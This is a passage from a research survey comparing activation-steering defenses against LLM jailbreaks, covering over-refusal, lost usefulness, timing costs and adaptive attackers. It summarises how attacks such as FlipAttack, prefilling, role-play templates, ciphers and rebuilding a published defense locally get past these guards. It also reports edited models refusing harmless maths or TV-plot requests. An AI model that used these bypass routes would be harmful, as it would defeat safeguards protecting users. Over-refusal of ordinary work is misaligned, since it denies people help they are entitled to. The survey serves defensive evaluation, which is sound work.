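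The second gap is that the proof doesn't cover harmless prompts outside the space that the sample spans. Sheng and colleagues measured how much of each new harmless activation lay in the directions that AlphaSteer treats as harmless. The share was between 95.9% and 99.3% of squared length across layers of Llama. This is high, but at the low end, the remaining 4.1% corresponds to a component about a fifth as long as the whole activation, because √0.041 is about 0.2.

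A smaller sample covers less of the range of harmless prompts. When the sample shrank from 14,000 prompts to 3,000, XSTest compliance on Llama fell from 91.2% to 58% and the win rate from 48.1% to 38.4%. Usefulness fell further with 1,000 prompts, even though a sample that small leaves at least 3,096 of the 4,096 directions exactly null, more than the 2,458 that AlphaSteer uses at the 60% setting. The guarantee was therefore exact for the 1,000 sampled prompts, but the model became less useful on new ones. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that also accept images, though the loss there was minor.

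Coverage can extend to subjects missing from the sample. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics prompts from it, Llama's score on GSM8K stayed at 84%, but Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%.

An independent test in October 2026 was less favorable. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful prompts per model, all of which that model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 variants that kept the harmful intent and 10 harmless neighbors. Half of the neighbors kept the structure of the request, and the other half reused its alarming words in an innocent question. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless neighbors not refused.

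| Model | Harmful refused, no edit | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | Harmless answered, no edit | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2% | 77.2% | 73.2% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 88.5% | 87.7% | 97.1% | 65.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% | 87.6% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0% | 73.6% | 79.7% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 74.8% |

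On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbors and AdaSteer about a third, although both original papers had reported almost no over-refusal on this model. Most of AlphaSteer's mistakes involved harmless requests with the same structure as a harmful one. Such prompts may differ from the ordinary instructions in the harmless sample in ways that the null space does not exclude. Canesse and colleagues tuned both methods on separate prompts of the same kinds, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the refusals. However, they departed from the original AdaSteer by applying its push toward compliance only in the last quarter of the layers, which may have weakened that push.

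AlphaSteer also lowered scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, by 2.5 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by about 10 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. MMLU questions are harmless, so an edit that fell to zero on harmless prompts would have left these scores unchanged.

### Attacks that resemble harmless prompts

The same property that protects harmless prompts can let attacks through. If an attack's hidden state lies mostly within the harmless space, the score w · h is small, so the model gets little push toward refusal.

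Sheng and colleagues' tests with FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of characters or words, fit this description. Against AdvPrompter, an attack that adds readable suffixes, Llama refused 99% of prompts at a strength of only 0.1. Against one version of FlipAttack, it refused 2% at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. Against another version, it refused 0%, 18% and 84% at the same strengths. The default strength for this model is 0.5, which is only just high enough, so a disguise with a slightly smaller score might get through.

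*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that AlphaSteer stopped most of the attack types tested but failed about half the time against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. The paper attributes this to hidden states that look harmless from the outset and so receive no useful correction. Raising α would not help if the score is zero.

Such overlap may be common. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states of seven jailbreak families in Llama-3.1-8B, and some overlapped with those of harmless prompts, including prompts from XSTest. However, the plots have only three dimensions, and groups that overlap there can still be separate in the full hidden-state space.

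In response, Dang and colleagues set the size of the edit without a refusal direction. Their method tracks how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens while it writes, compared with how widely it did so at the end of the prompt. A running score C, between 0 and 1, rises when attention stays unusually diffuse. The method then multiplies one layer's recent updates to the hidden state by

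ω = 1 − β × C

with a lower limit of −1. If the sensitivity β is 2, a score of 0.1 shrinks the update to 80% of its size, while a score of 0.75 gives −0.5 and reverses it. On Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Dang and colleagues report a higher average DSR and less over-refusal than with seven other defenses. They caution that harmless replies can also raise C, so the score controls the strength of the edit but does not identify harmful prompts.

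## What the edits cost in usefulness

An edit can make a model refuse harmless requests, answer them badly, ignore part of an instruction or make calculation mistakes. No single benchmark detects all of these problems. Kwon and colleagues ran four tests on the same edited models when they compared ALTSTEER with earlier methods. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains competition problems. All figures are percentages.

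| Model | Edit | XSTest compliance | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 93.6 | 50.0 | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 87.6 | 37.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdaSteer | 94.4 | 50.0 | 71.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 48.0 | 73.8 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 50.0 | 74.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 96.8 | 50.0 | 82.9 | 47.2 |
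| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST | 93.2 | 47.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaSteer | 90.4 | 48.4 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeSwitch | 74.4 | 48.5 | 82.1 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALTSTEER | 95.2 | 51.1 | 83.2 | 48.0 |

Qwen could hardly do arithmetic with CAST or AdaSteer, and with SafeSwitch it failed to fully answer about a quarter of XSTest's harmless questions. Yet its win rates suggested that all four edits did almost no harm. AdaSteer's own paper had no mathematics test, so it could not have revealed the loss of arithmetic on Qwen.

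### What each test detects

AlpacaEval mostly contains everyday requests, so its win rate falls when an edit makes ordinary answers worse or replaces them with refusals. But AlpacaEval can miss a total failure on a kind of request it rarely includes. The 0.98 correlation between its rankings of chat models and human preferences shows that it can rank different models, but not that it can detect narrow damage to one of them.

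MT-Bench also grades written answers, so the 2026 retest of LED found losses that a multiple-choice test could have missed. It has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight subjects. If an edit lowered the mathematics score from 7 to 1 and didn't change the other subjects' scores, the overall score would fall by just 0.75.

XSTest's 250 questions, such as how to kill a Python process, test whether a model answers or refuses, but they are a poor measure of the answer's quality. The judge in the AdaSteer and AlphaSteer studies is instructed to count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate it is. Over-refusal figures from other studies can measure something different. Tripwire's come from a search for refusal words in MT-Bench answers, so they are not comparable with XSTest scores.

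IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, so it avoids the biases of a judge model. It revealed CC-Delta's main loss of usefulness. However, it doesn't check whether the content of a reply is correct.

Mathematics tests require a correct final answer, usually after several steps, so even a small error can lower the score. They also show whether a detector trained on ordinary requests misfires on unfamiliar ones. The score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so researchers have to read the replies to find the cause of a low score.

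### Comparing edits at the same cost

Most edits have a setting that trades usefulness for safety, usually the steering strength. A comparison at one setting per method can therefore favor whichever method the researchers happened to set well. Suppose a model answers 95% of harmless questions before any edit, and two edits give these results:

| Strength | DSR, edit A | Harmless answered, edit A | DSR, edit B | Harmless answered, edit B |
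|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 94% | 70% | 91% |
| Medium | 80% | 91% | 78% | 86% |
| High | 96% | 62% | 88% | 84% |

A comparison of edit A at low strength with edit B at high strength would show B blocking far more attacks, but reversing the settings would make A seem better.

A fairer method is to fix the largest acceptable loss of usefulness and then find the safest setting within it:

maximize S(α), subject to Uⱼ(0) − Uⱼ(α) ≤ ε for every utility measure j

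S is the safety score, Uⱼ is the score on utility test j, α is the strength and ε is the limit. If ε is 5 percentage points, the best allowed settings are A at medium strength and B at low strength, and A has the higher safety score, 80% to 70%. If ε is 12 points, B can run at high strength and has the higher score, 88% to 80%. Researchers should therefore report results at several limits, as Assogba and colleagues did for CC-Delta. They should also apply the limit to each measure separately, because a large drop on one test may not show up in a good average.

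The limit has to be larger than the random error in the tests. On 100 questions with 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Sheng and colleagues used samples of this size for mathematics, so AlphaSteer's apparent gain from 81% to 84% on Llama is very weak evidence of improvement. Researchers also need to choose the settings on separate prompts.

The studies by Sheng and colleagues and of AdaSteer both include curves of this kind, made by varying the settings of Jailbreak Antidote and of Surgical, a method that tries to remove the causes of false refusals from the steering vector. In both studies, usefulness fell as these edits blocked more attacks. However, the main tables report one setting per method, and later papers are most likely to repeat those figures.

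### The same defenses in different papers

Three groups tested Jailbreak Antidote, and two of them also tested CAST against jailbreaks. The DSRs are averages over each group's own attacks, and all figures are percentages. Zhao and colleagues developed AdaSteer.

| Model | Tested by | DSR, no defense | DSR, Jailbreak Antidote | DSR, CAST | Win rate, Jailbreak Antidote | Win rate, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
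| Gemma-2-9B | Shen and colleagues | 54.5 | 78.1 | not tested | 47.4 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | Zhao and colleagues | 30.29 | 41.57 | 34.14 | 47.3 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sheng and colleagues | 24.69 | 43.94 | 72.97 | 36.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shen and colleagues | 63.1 | 78.0 | not tested | 51.9 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhao and colleagues | 44.6 | 76.57 | 63.43 | 45.9 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sheng and colleagues | 48.0 | 76.94 | 80.57 | 47.3 | 31.1 |
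| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhao and colleagues | 41.43 | 69.57 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sheng and colleagues | 20.57 | 47.09 | 67.31 | 32.4 | 26.9 |

In the two later studies, Jailbreak Antidote beat CAST on all three models tested by Zhao and colleagues but lost to CAST on all three tested by Sheng and colleagues.

The original paper's results differ from later ones partly because the papers tested different attacks. Shen and colleagues reused prompts from earlier studies, and Gemma already resisted more than half of them without the defense. The later studies added ciphers, encodings and requests hidden in code. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Gemma, Jailbreak Antidote stopped 98% of GCG attacks, but only 1% of requests in rare languages and none of the cipher attacks.

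The choice of attacks does not explain why CAST did much better in one study than in the other. Six of the seven attack families were the same, and on those six CAST's average DSR on Gemma was 39% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 79% in Sheng and colleagues'. The clearest case is AIM, a fixed role-play template that both groups combined with questions from the same collection. CAST stopped 8% of these prompts in one study and 91% in the other, although the undefended model stopped almost none in either.

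The settings are a more likely cause. On Gemma, the version of CAST that stopped few attacks had a win rate of 50.3%, which suggests it rarely intervened, while the version that stopped many had a win rate of 24.7%. The two groups seem to have tested CAST at very different points on its trade-off between safety and usefulness. Jailbreak Antidote shows a smaller difference of the same kind, with win rates on Gemma of 47.3% and 36.8%.

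The judges also followed different rules. Shen and colleagues' judge rates an irrelevant reply 1 out of 10, which counts as a successful defense. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether the reply explicitly rejected the request, so an irrelevant reply would count as a successful attack. Sheng and colleagues got such a reply when they gave Llama with Jailbreak Antidote an encoded request for a plan to steal company data. The model replied with a solution to an unrelated puzzle about the letters in "mathematics", which is useless to an attacker but is not a refusal.

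Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully. AdaSteer had the highest average DSR in its own paper, and AlphaSteer beat every rival defense in its own. Sheng and colleagues also included 900 mathematics problems among the harmless prompts used to build AlphaSteer, whereas the original version of CAST learned from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. This gave AlphaSteer an advantage on the mathematics tests, though probably a small one, since removing these problems barely changed its scores.

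Some of the printed figures may also be wrong. In Sheng and colleagues' table, Jailbreak Antidote's seven scores on Gemma average 29.9%, but the printed average is 43.94%. The GCG score of 1% is probably a misprint for 100%, which would give almost exactly the printed average. CAST's scores on Llama average 83.1%, but the printed average is 80.57%.

### Why CAST scored zero in mathematics

CAST scored 0% on both mathematics tests with all three models in Sheng and colleagues' study. To find out why, they plotted the similarity scores that CAST's gate computes for Llama-3.1-8B. Most mathematics problems fell on the side of the threshold where the gate adds the refusal vector, so the model refused harmless problems.

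Kwon and colleagues found nearly the same result. They used CAST's own search procedure to choose a layer and threshold for Llama, and the gate still flagged many mathematics problems. This makes a coding error in one laboratory a less likely explanation. The search only separates harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, so it doesn't control whether the gate flags other kinds of prompts, such as mathematics problems.

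An operator might fix the problem for mathematics by adding it to the harmless examples and choosing a new threshold, but the same failure could still appear with legal documents, computer code or any other kind of text missing from the examples. Everyday requests can also trigger the gate. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, Llama with CAST refused to summarize the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*.

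### Steering for other purposes can weaken refusal

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, such as making them more open or less likely to flatter the user. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such steering changes how easily a model can be jailbroken, using Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

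One study built nine vectors from multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. For each question, it subtracted the hidden state for the answer without the trait from the hidden state for the answer with it, then averaged the differences. It added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave the models 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple attacks. One attack told the model to begin with a sentence of agreement, and the other banned apologies and words such as "cannot".

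Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. The changes were typically below 15 points on plain requests and much larger under the two attacks. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering toward cooperation with other AI systems made them less successful. A trait's effect on safety is therefore hard to predict from its name.

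A better guide was the overlap between the vector and the refusal direction, measured by cosine similarity. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how much the attack success rate changed per unit of strength:

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a straight line relating the slope to the cosine similarity. Under the attack that dictates the opening sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 for five of the six models, so vectors that pointed more strongly against refusal helped the attack more. On Qwen2.5-14B, the fitted line had a coefficient of −180.7. A vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction would therefore raise the ASR by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a vector with a similarity of 0, or 27 points more at a strength of 1.5.

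The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, did not show this relationship under this attack, though it did with plain requests and under the other attack. Each line was also fitted to only nine vectors. The coefficients were larger for larger Qwen models, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that those models are more sensitive. Longer steering vectors in the larger models could also explain the difference, because cosine similarity does not measure length.

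To test whether the overlap causes the effect, the group removed it from each vector before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

Removing the overlap with the refusal direction typically reduced the average change in attack success rate by 15% to 25%. For Qwen2.5-14B under one attack, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap therefore causes part of the change, but most of it remained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part that was removed.

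The same vectors also affected how often models refused harmless requests. A self-awareness vector, which pointed against refusal, made these false refusals rarer in the Qwen models, and a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which pointed toward refusal, made them much more common. An operator who steers a model for style or personality should therefore test the jailbreak defense with that steering on.

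Li and colleagues report that steering left general ability almost unchanged, but their evidence is weak. Gemma-7B scored 22.0% on MMLU in every condition, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so this test could hardly have revealed any damage. On Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU score changed by up to 12.3 points.

### Steering toward a safe alternative

One objection to these defenses is that they produce only blunt refusals. A person who asks how to get revenge on a colleague might benefit more from a short explanation and advice on resolving the dispute. ALTSTEER is meant to steer a model toward that kind of reply.

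The method uses two directions. Kwon and colleagues computed the refusal direction as AdaSteer's developers did. For the alternative direction, they gave the model the same harmful requests with two system prompts. In one they told it to refuse, explain why and suggest a safe alternative, and in the other to refuse in one sentence. They then took the difference between the average hidden states for the two prompts and subtracted the part that lies along the refusal direction.

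A gate computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's last hidden state and the refusal direction at every layer. If the average is above zero, the system steers the reply, and the balance between the two directions changes as the reply grows:

refusal strength at token i = a × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength at token i = b × (1 + √(i/T))

T, the maximum reply length, is set to 512 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, a is 1.5 and b is 1, so the strengths start at 1.5 and 1, change to 0.75 and 1.5 after 128 tokens, and reach 0 and 2 at the maximum length. The model begins by refusing and then moves toward an alternative.

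For requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's replies that both refused and offered an alternative from 12.9% to 79.0%. Qwen2.5-7B already did this 96.0% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Blunt refusals thus depend partly on the model, but an edit can also make them more common, as CAST did when it lowered Qwen's share to 67.7%.

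The more helpful replies also contained more harmful material. Over four sets of harmful requests, Kwon and colleagues measured how often Llama offered an alternative and how many of those replies were unsafe:

| Edit on Llama-3.1-8B | Replies with an alternative | Unsafe share of those replies | Replies with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 30.7% | 2.0% | 30.1% |
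| AdaSteer | 39.4% | 10.7% | 35.1% |
| Alternative direction only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

Unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% to 13% of all replies. Starting with the refusal direction helps, since using the alternative direction alone made more of the alternatives unsafe. But the model's overall refusal rate hardly changed, so some of the unsafe replies may have replaced plain refusals that revealed nothing.

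ALTSTEER has also not been shown to stop jailbreaks. The four test sets contain plain harmful requests, and the gate opens only if the prompt already points toward refusal. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal could therefore keep the gate closed. Even without disguises, the gate missed about 23% of harmful prompts on Llama, though 96% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. The method improves how a model refuses, but it would need a different gate to make the model refuse more attacks. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a refusal in a second pass may give better replies, though this requires another call to a model.

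### What the tests leave out

The usefulness tests in these studies are mostly single questions. MT-Bench adds one follow-up, far short of a fifty-turn conversation. A small edit at every token could gradually change the tone or accuracy of a long exchange, and a false alarm late in a conversation could interrupt work the user has spent an hour on. Kwon and colleagues examined their gate over several turns, but a stable gate does not guarantee good answers.

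None of the benchmarks in the table at the start of this section tests tool use, such as searching files or running programs. An agent may call the model many times for one task, and each call is another chance for a gate to raise a false alarm. Tool calls also need an exact format, so the kind of damage that IFEval detects could stop an agent altogether.

The evaluations use languages other than English mainly as attacks. AdaSteer raised Gemma's DSR against harmful requests in rare languages from 1% to 86%. The study did not pair these with harmless requests in the same languages, and a model that refused everything written in them would have scored 100%. The model could become much less useful to speakers of those languages without any change in the reported scores.

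There is also little evidence on large models. Shen and colleagues tested models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but those date from 2024. Zhao and colleagues list larger models as untested, as do Sheng and colleagues. The October 2026 PatchBench study included Llama-4-Scout, a larger and newer model, and AlphaSteer caused about as much over-refusal on that model as on Llama-3.1-8B.

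## What the edits cost in time and memory

Besides making answers worse, an edit can make them slower or more expensive to produce. An operator has five costs to consider:

- Preparation is the one-time work of finding the direction, neurons or features to edit.
- Time to the first token is how long the user waits while the model processes the prompt.
- Time per later token determines how fast the rest of the reply appears.
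- Memory is the space that vectors, matrices and detectors take up on the GPU, the chip that runs the model.
- Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces for all its users together.

### Preparation

Computing an edit is usually quick. Zhao and colleagues needed 79 to 92 seconds to select Tripwire's neurons on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 31 to 44 seconds for the older probe method. Training an autoencoder takes longer. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers models that control robots. Its edit took seconds to compute, but even a small autoencoder took about one GPU-hour to train for each robot task.

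Choosing the layer and strength can take much more work than computing the edit. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models toward honesty and compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The best layers were 29% to 40% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, so the search has to be repeated for each new model. Testing all 80 layers of the Llama model at five strengths on 112 prompts would require generating 44,800 replies and scoring each one with a judge model. Herbster and colleagues suggest testing only the middle layers on a small set of prompts.

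### How much arithmetic an edit adds

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore does about 16 billion operations per token, not counting the work of comparing the token with earlier ones. If its hidden state has 4,096 numbers, an edit at one layer adds:

- vector addition: 4,096 operations
- multiplication by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix: 2 × 4,096² ≈ 34 million
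- full pass through an autoencoder with 131,072 features: 2 × 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 2.1 billion

In the last line, one factor of 2 counts the multiplications and additions, and the other counts the encoder and decoder. The table compares these figures with the model's own computation. It uses 2 bytes per stored number, so the model itself takes up 16 GB.

| Edit at one layer | Share of the model's arithmetic | Extra memory |
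|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | 0.00003% | 8 KB |
| Matrix | 0.2% | 34 MB |
| Full autoencoder pass | 13% | 2.1 GB |

The extra time and memory grow with the number of edited layers. Using a different matrix at each of 32 layers would add about 7% to the arithmetic and 1.1 GB to memory.

Many edits can be simplified. AlphaSteer's matrix is equivalent to one weighted sum and one vector, which together take about 16,000 operations instead of 34 million. CC-Delta needs no autoencoder at runtime because its edit reduces to a fixed vector. Clamping a single feature may need only that feature's weights in the encoder and decoder. However, some autoencoders compare all the features to decide which are active, so the full encoder must run.

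When a GPU serves one user, it typically spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating with them. The percentages for the matrix and the autoencoder are still a reasonable guide to the added time, because the GPU has to fetch their weights too. By this estimate, adding a vector should cause no measurable delay.

### Measured delays

Herbster and colleagues' timings on Llama-3.3-70B fit this estimate. They tested one edit that added a fixed vector to every token and two that changed a token's hidden state only if it fell below a threshold. On four H100 GPUs, with one prompt at a time, the model took 60.88 milliseconds (ms) per token without an edit and between 60.62 and 61.29 ms with one. One edited version was faster than the unedited model, so the differences are probably noise. Memory use rose from 141.7 to 142.0 GB.

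But a small fixed delay can be easy to miss in a large model, because each token already takes a long time. The gap between the fastest and slowest versions was 0.67 ms, about 1% of the time per token. For a small model that takes 5 ms per token, the same delay would be 13%.

More complex edits slow generation more noticeably. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which uses small neural networks to recognize unsafe hidden states and calculate a correction. On Qwen2-1.5B, with one H200 GPU and a batch size of 1, the calculation took 2.40 ms per steered token. An earlier method that searches for the correction by gradient descent took 190.67 ms with its usual 100 steps.

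Tran and colleagues reduced BarrierSteer's networks from 23.6 million parameters to 0.8 million. This cut the arithmetic thirtyfold but the delay by less than half, from 2.40 to 1.28 ms. Most of the delay therefore does not come from the networks' size, which suggests that starting each operation takes a large fixed amount of time.

Miao and colleagues found a similar fixed delay in a robot-control model on one B200 GPU. They used a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes running. Each request took 127.12 ms without steering, 157.97 ms with their matrix edit, 158.58 ms with a simple vector addition, and 157.40 ms with a vector derived from an autoencoder. All three edits therefore added about 30 ms, regardless of their arithmetic. They attribute the delay to the software's handling of the hook.

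That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The hook ran ten times per request, so each call added about 3 ms, but Herbster and colleagues also used hooks and found no measurable delay. One possible reason is that a hook can stop the software from using a faster, precompiled version of a model. In that case the delay would depend on the software and could disappear if developers built the edit into the model's code.

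Tripwire's timings also suggest that the software implementation affects the delay. On H100 GPUs, the gated version took 1.13 times as long as the undefended model with the smaller set of neurons and 1.15 times as long with the larger one. The steering method from *Representation Engineering* took 1.27 times as long, although its arithmetic is simple. Building Tripwire's clamp into the weights removed the delay. Zhao and colleagues do not give the batch size.

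### Why short refusals distort the timing

A defense can look fast because it makes the model write less. Suppose a model takes 20 ms per token and an edit adds 2 ms to each. On an attack, the undefended model writes a harmful 400-token answer in 8 seconds, while the edited model writes a 40-token refusal in 0.88 seconds, so the edit seems to make the model about nine times faster. On a harmless question with a 400-token answer, the edited model takes 8.8 seconds instead of 8, so the true slowdown is 10%.

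Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, give a real example. SafeRI is a defense for models that accept images as well as text. It adds a set of safety weights when a detector finds that the reply is becoming unsafe. Ma and colleagues timed it on 20 harmful prompts, using one H200 GPU with a batch size of 1. Multiplying the time per reply by the speed gives the approximate length of the replies:

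| Version | Time per reply | Speed | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 7.525 s | 32.7 tokens/s | 246 tokens |
| Safety weights always on | 5.023 s | 13.6 tokens/s | 68 tokens |
| SafeRI, gated | 8.929 s | 20.5 tokens/s | 183 tokens |

With the safety weights always on, replies finished 33% sooner even though the model produced tokens at less than half the speed. Ma and colleagues attribute this to shorter replies. They also point out that tokens per second can make longer replies look faster, because the fixed time spent on steps such as processing the image is spread over more tokens. It would be best to compare the versions with each generating the same number of tokens.

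Zhao and colleagues timed Tripwire on MT-Bench's ordinary questions because refusals are shorter than normal answers, which can make an edit look faster than it is. Using ordinary questions reduces this distortion, but some remains for edits that cause many false refusals. The *Representation Engineering* method refused most of these questions on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may slow the generation of each token by even more than the factor of 1.27 suggests.

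Tran and colleagues also measured BarrierSteer's total generation time on harmful requests, where it rose 12%, from 35.27 to 39.44 seconds. If the edited replies were shorter than the unedited ones, the slowdown on ordinary questions would be larger than 12%.

Runtime per query for Jailbreak Antidote should be read with the same caution. Shen and colleagues state that the method adds no tokens to the prompt and no delay. Its design does avoid extra tokens, and the arithmetic it adds is unlikely to cause a large delay. But time per query depends on both the model's speed and the length of its replies, so a low figure on attack prompts could partly reflect short, successful refusals. Reply length matters less in a comparison with SmoothLLM, because SmoothLLM has to run several copies of each prompt.

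### Why a gate may process the prompt twice

A model processes all the prompt's tokens together, one layer at a time, and stores intermediate results that it uses to generate the reply. A detector that reads an early layer can classify the prompt before the later layers run. For example, CAST's detector for Hermes 2 Pro reads layer 7, so the system can edit any later layer without processing the prompt again.

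Tripwire's detector also needs neurons from the upper layers, so it can flag a prompt only after the model has processed the whole prompt without the clamp. The clamp should apply to every token, so the system has to process a flagged prompt again. A harmless prompt needs no second pass if the software keeps the results of the first, but a simple implementation may discard them and start over.

The extra pass adds the most delay when the prompt is long. Suppose a model takes 0.4 seconds to process a long document and 10 ms to generate each reply token. A second pass raises the time to the first token from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds and adds about 12% to the total time for a 300-token reply. For a one-sentence question, the extra pass would be too short to notice, so it probably doesn't explain most of Tripwire's 13% to 15% delay on MT-Bench, where the prompts are short.

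Some methods need still more passes. NeuroArmor also runs safe variants of the prompt, and REINS starts the answer with the unedited model, then generates the answer again with the edit.

A system could avoid a second pass by editing only the reply, but the edit may then be much weaker. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to conceal its mistakes, which lowered its honesty score to 24 out of 100. Adding a fixed vector to every token, including the prompt's, raised the score to 75, compared with 38 when they added it only to the reply's tokens. They did not test jailbreaks, where the difference could be smaller.

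SafeRI avoids reprocessing by delaying its edit by one token. Its detector reads the last layer before each token is chosen, and a warning switches on the safety weights from the next token onward, too late to change the token being generated. The system can still respond to a reply that becomes harmful partway through.

### Many users on one machine

Servers usually process a batch of users' requests together, so that the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it for everyone. An edit that is the same for all users fits easily into this arrangement. If the edits differ, the software has to keep track of which one belongs to each request:

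h′ᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ × rᵢ

Here i is the user, and αᵢ is zero if that user's gate is closed. This takes little memory and time for vectors, but if 100 users each needed a different 34 MB matrix, the GPU would have to store and fetch 3.4 GB for one layer. An edit built into the shared weights cannot vary between users, so an operator who wants to gate Tripwire for each user has to use the slower runtime version.

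One user's edit can also delay everyone else in the batch. Suppose 32 users share a GPU, and each user's next token has an independent 5% chance of needing an edit. The chance that at least one token needs an edit is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Unless the software can run the edit alongside other work, most steps would be delayed.

Edits to the prompt also make saved results harder to reuse. Many services begin every conversation with the same long instructions, which they process once and save. The edited and unedited models produce different results for these instructions, so the server has to store both versions or recompute one when a gate opens.

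None of the six studies in this section measured throughput on a server shared by many users. Herbster and colleagues limit their claims to one request at a time. They ran their judge model on vLLM, a program for serving many requests efficiently, but steered the test models through ordinary hooks. Their result suggests that a simple edit need not slow a single conversation. Operators would still have to measure throughput with the serving software they plan to use.

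### Use in production

These six studies also identify no major provider that edits activations in a public product to stop jailbreaks, though a provider could do so without announcing it.

Reading activations seems closer to practical use than editing them. Tran and colleagues cite work on frontier models in which classifiers use hidden states to detect unsafe behavior, and they describe the results as promising in production-grade settings. These classifiers can reuse hidden states the model has already computed, whereas a separate language model would have to process the text again. They also avoid the second pass and the problems with saved results, because they change nothing inside the model. Tran and colleagues list extending BarrierSteer to frontier models as future work.

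## Attackers who adapt and models that reason

Most tests of runtime edits use a fixed list of attack prompts, many of them older than the defense. A good score shows that the edit stops those prompts, but it is weak evidence that the edit would stop an attacker who knows the defense and keeps changing the prompt to get past it.

Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each new prompt has a 2% chance of getting past a defense. A test with one prompt per request would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. An attacker who makes 40 independent attempts at the same request would succeed about 55% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and one who learns from each failure should do better.

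### What the attacker can see

Some attackers, like users of a commercial chatbot, see only the model's answers. PAIR works under this restriction, and most of its attacks still succeeded when CC-Delta's strength was low enough to keep the model useful. Other attackers run the model themselves, so they can read its hidden states and calculate how changing the prompt would affect those states. The strongest attackers also know the defense's vectors and thresholds.

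This distinction is less clear for a service built on an open model. Its users see only the model's answers, but they can download the same model, rebuild a published defense on their own copy, and look for prompts that defeat it there.

Derya and Sunar cite two results that show how misleading fixed tests can be. Bailey and colleagues bypassed several leading defenses that monitor hidden states. Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate on both public models protected by Circuit Breakers, a training-based defense, after making only three changes to an attack from its original evaluation. Both groups altered the model's internal inputs directly, which requires running the model themselves, so their results do not apply to attackers who can only type prompts.

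### A rebuilt detector

JBShield flags a prompt only when two signals are both present. On Llama-3-8B, Derya and Sunar's attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against JBShield's detector and up to 30.7% against the full defense. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), detects jailbreaks but does not edit anything, so an operator would have to pair it with an edit or a fixed refusal.

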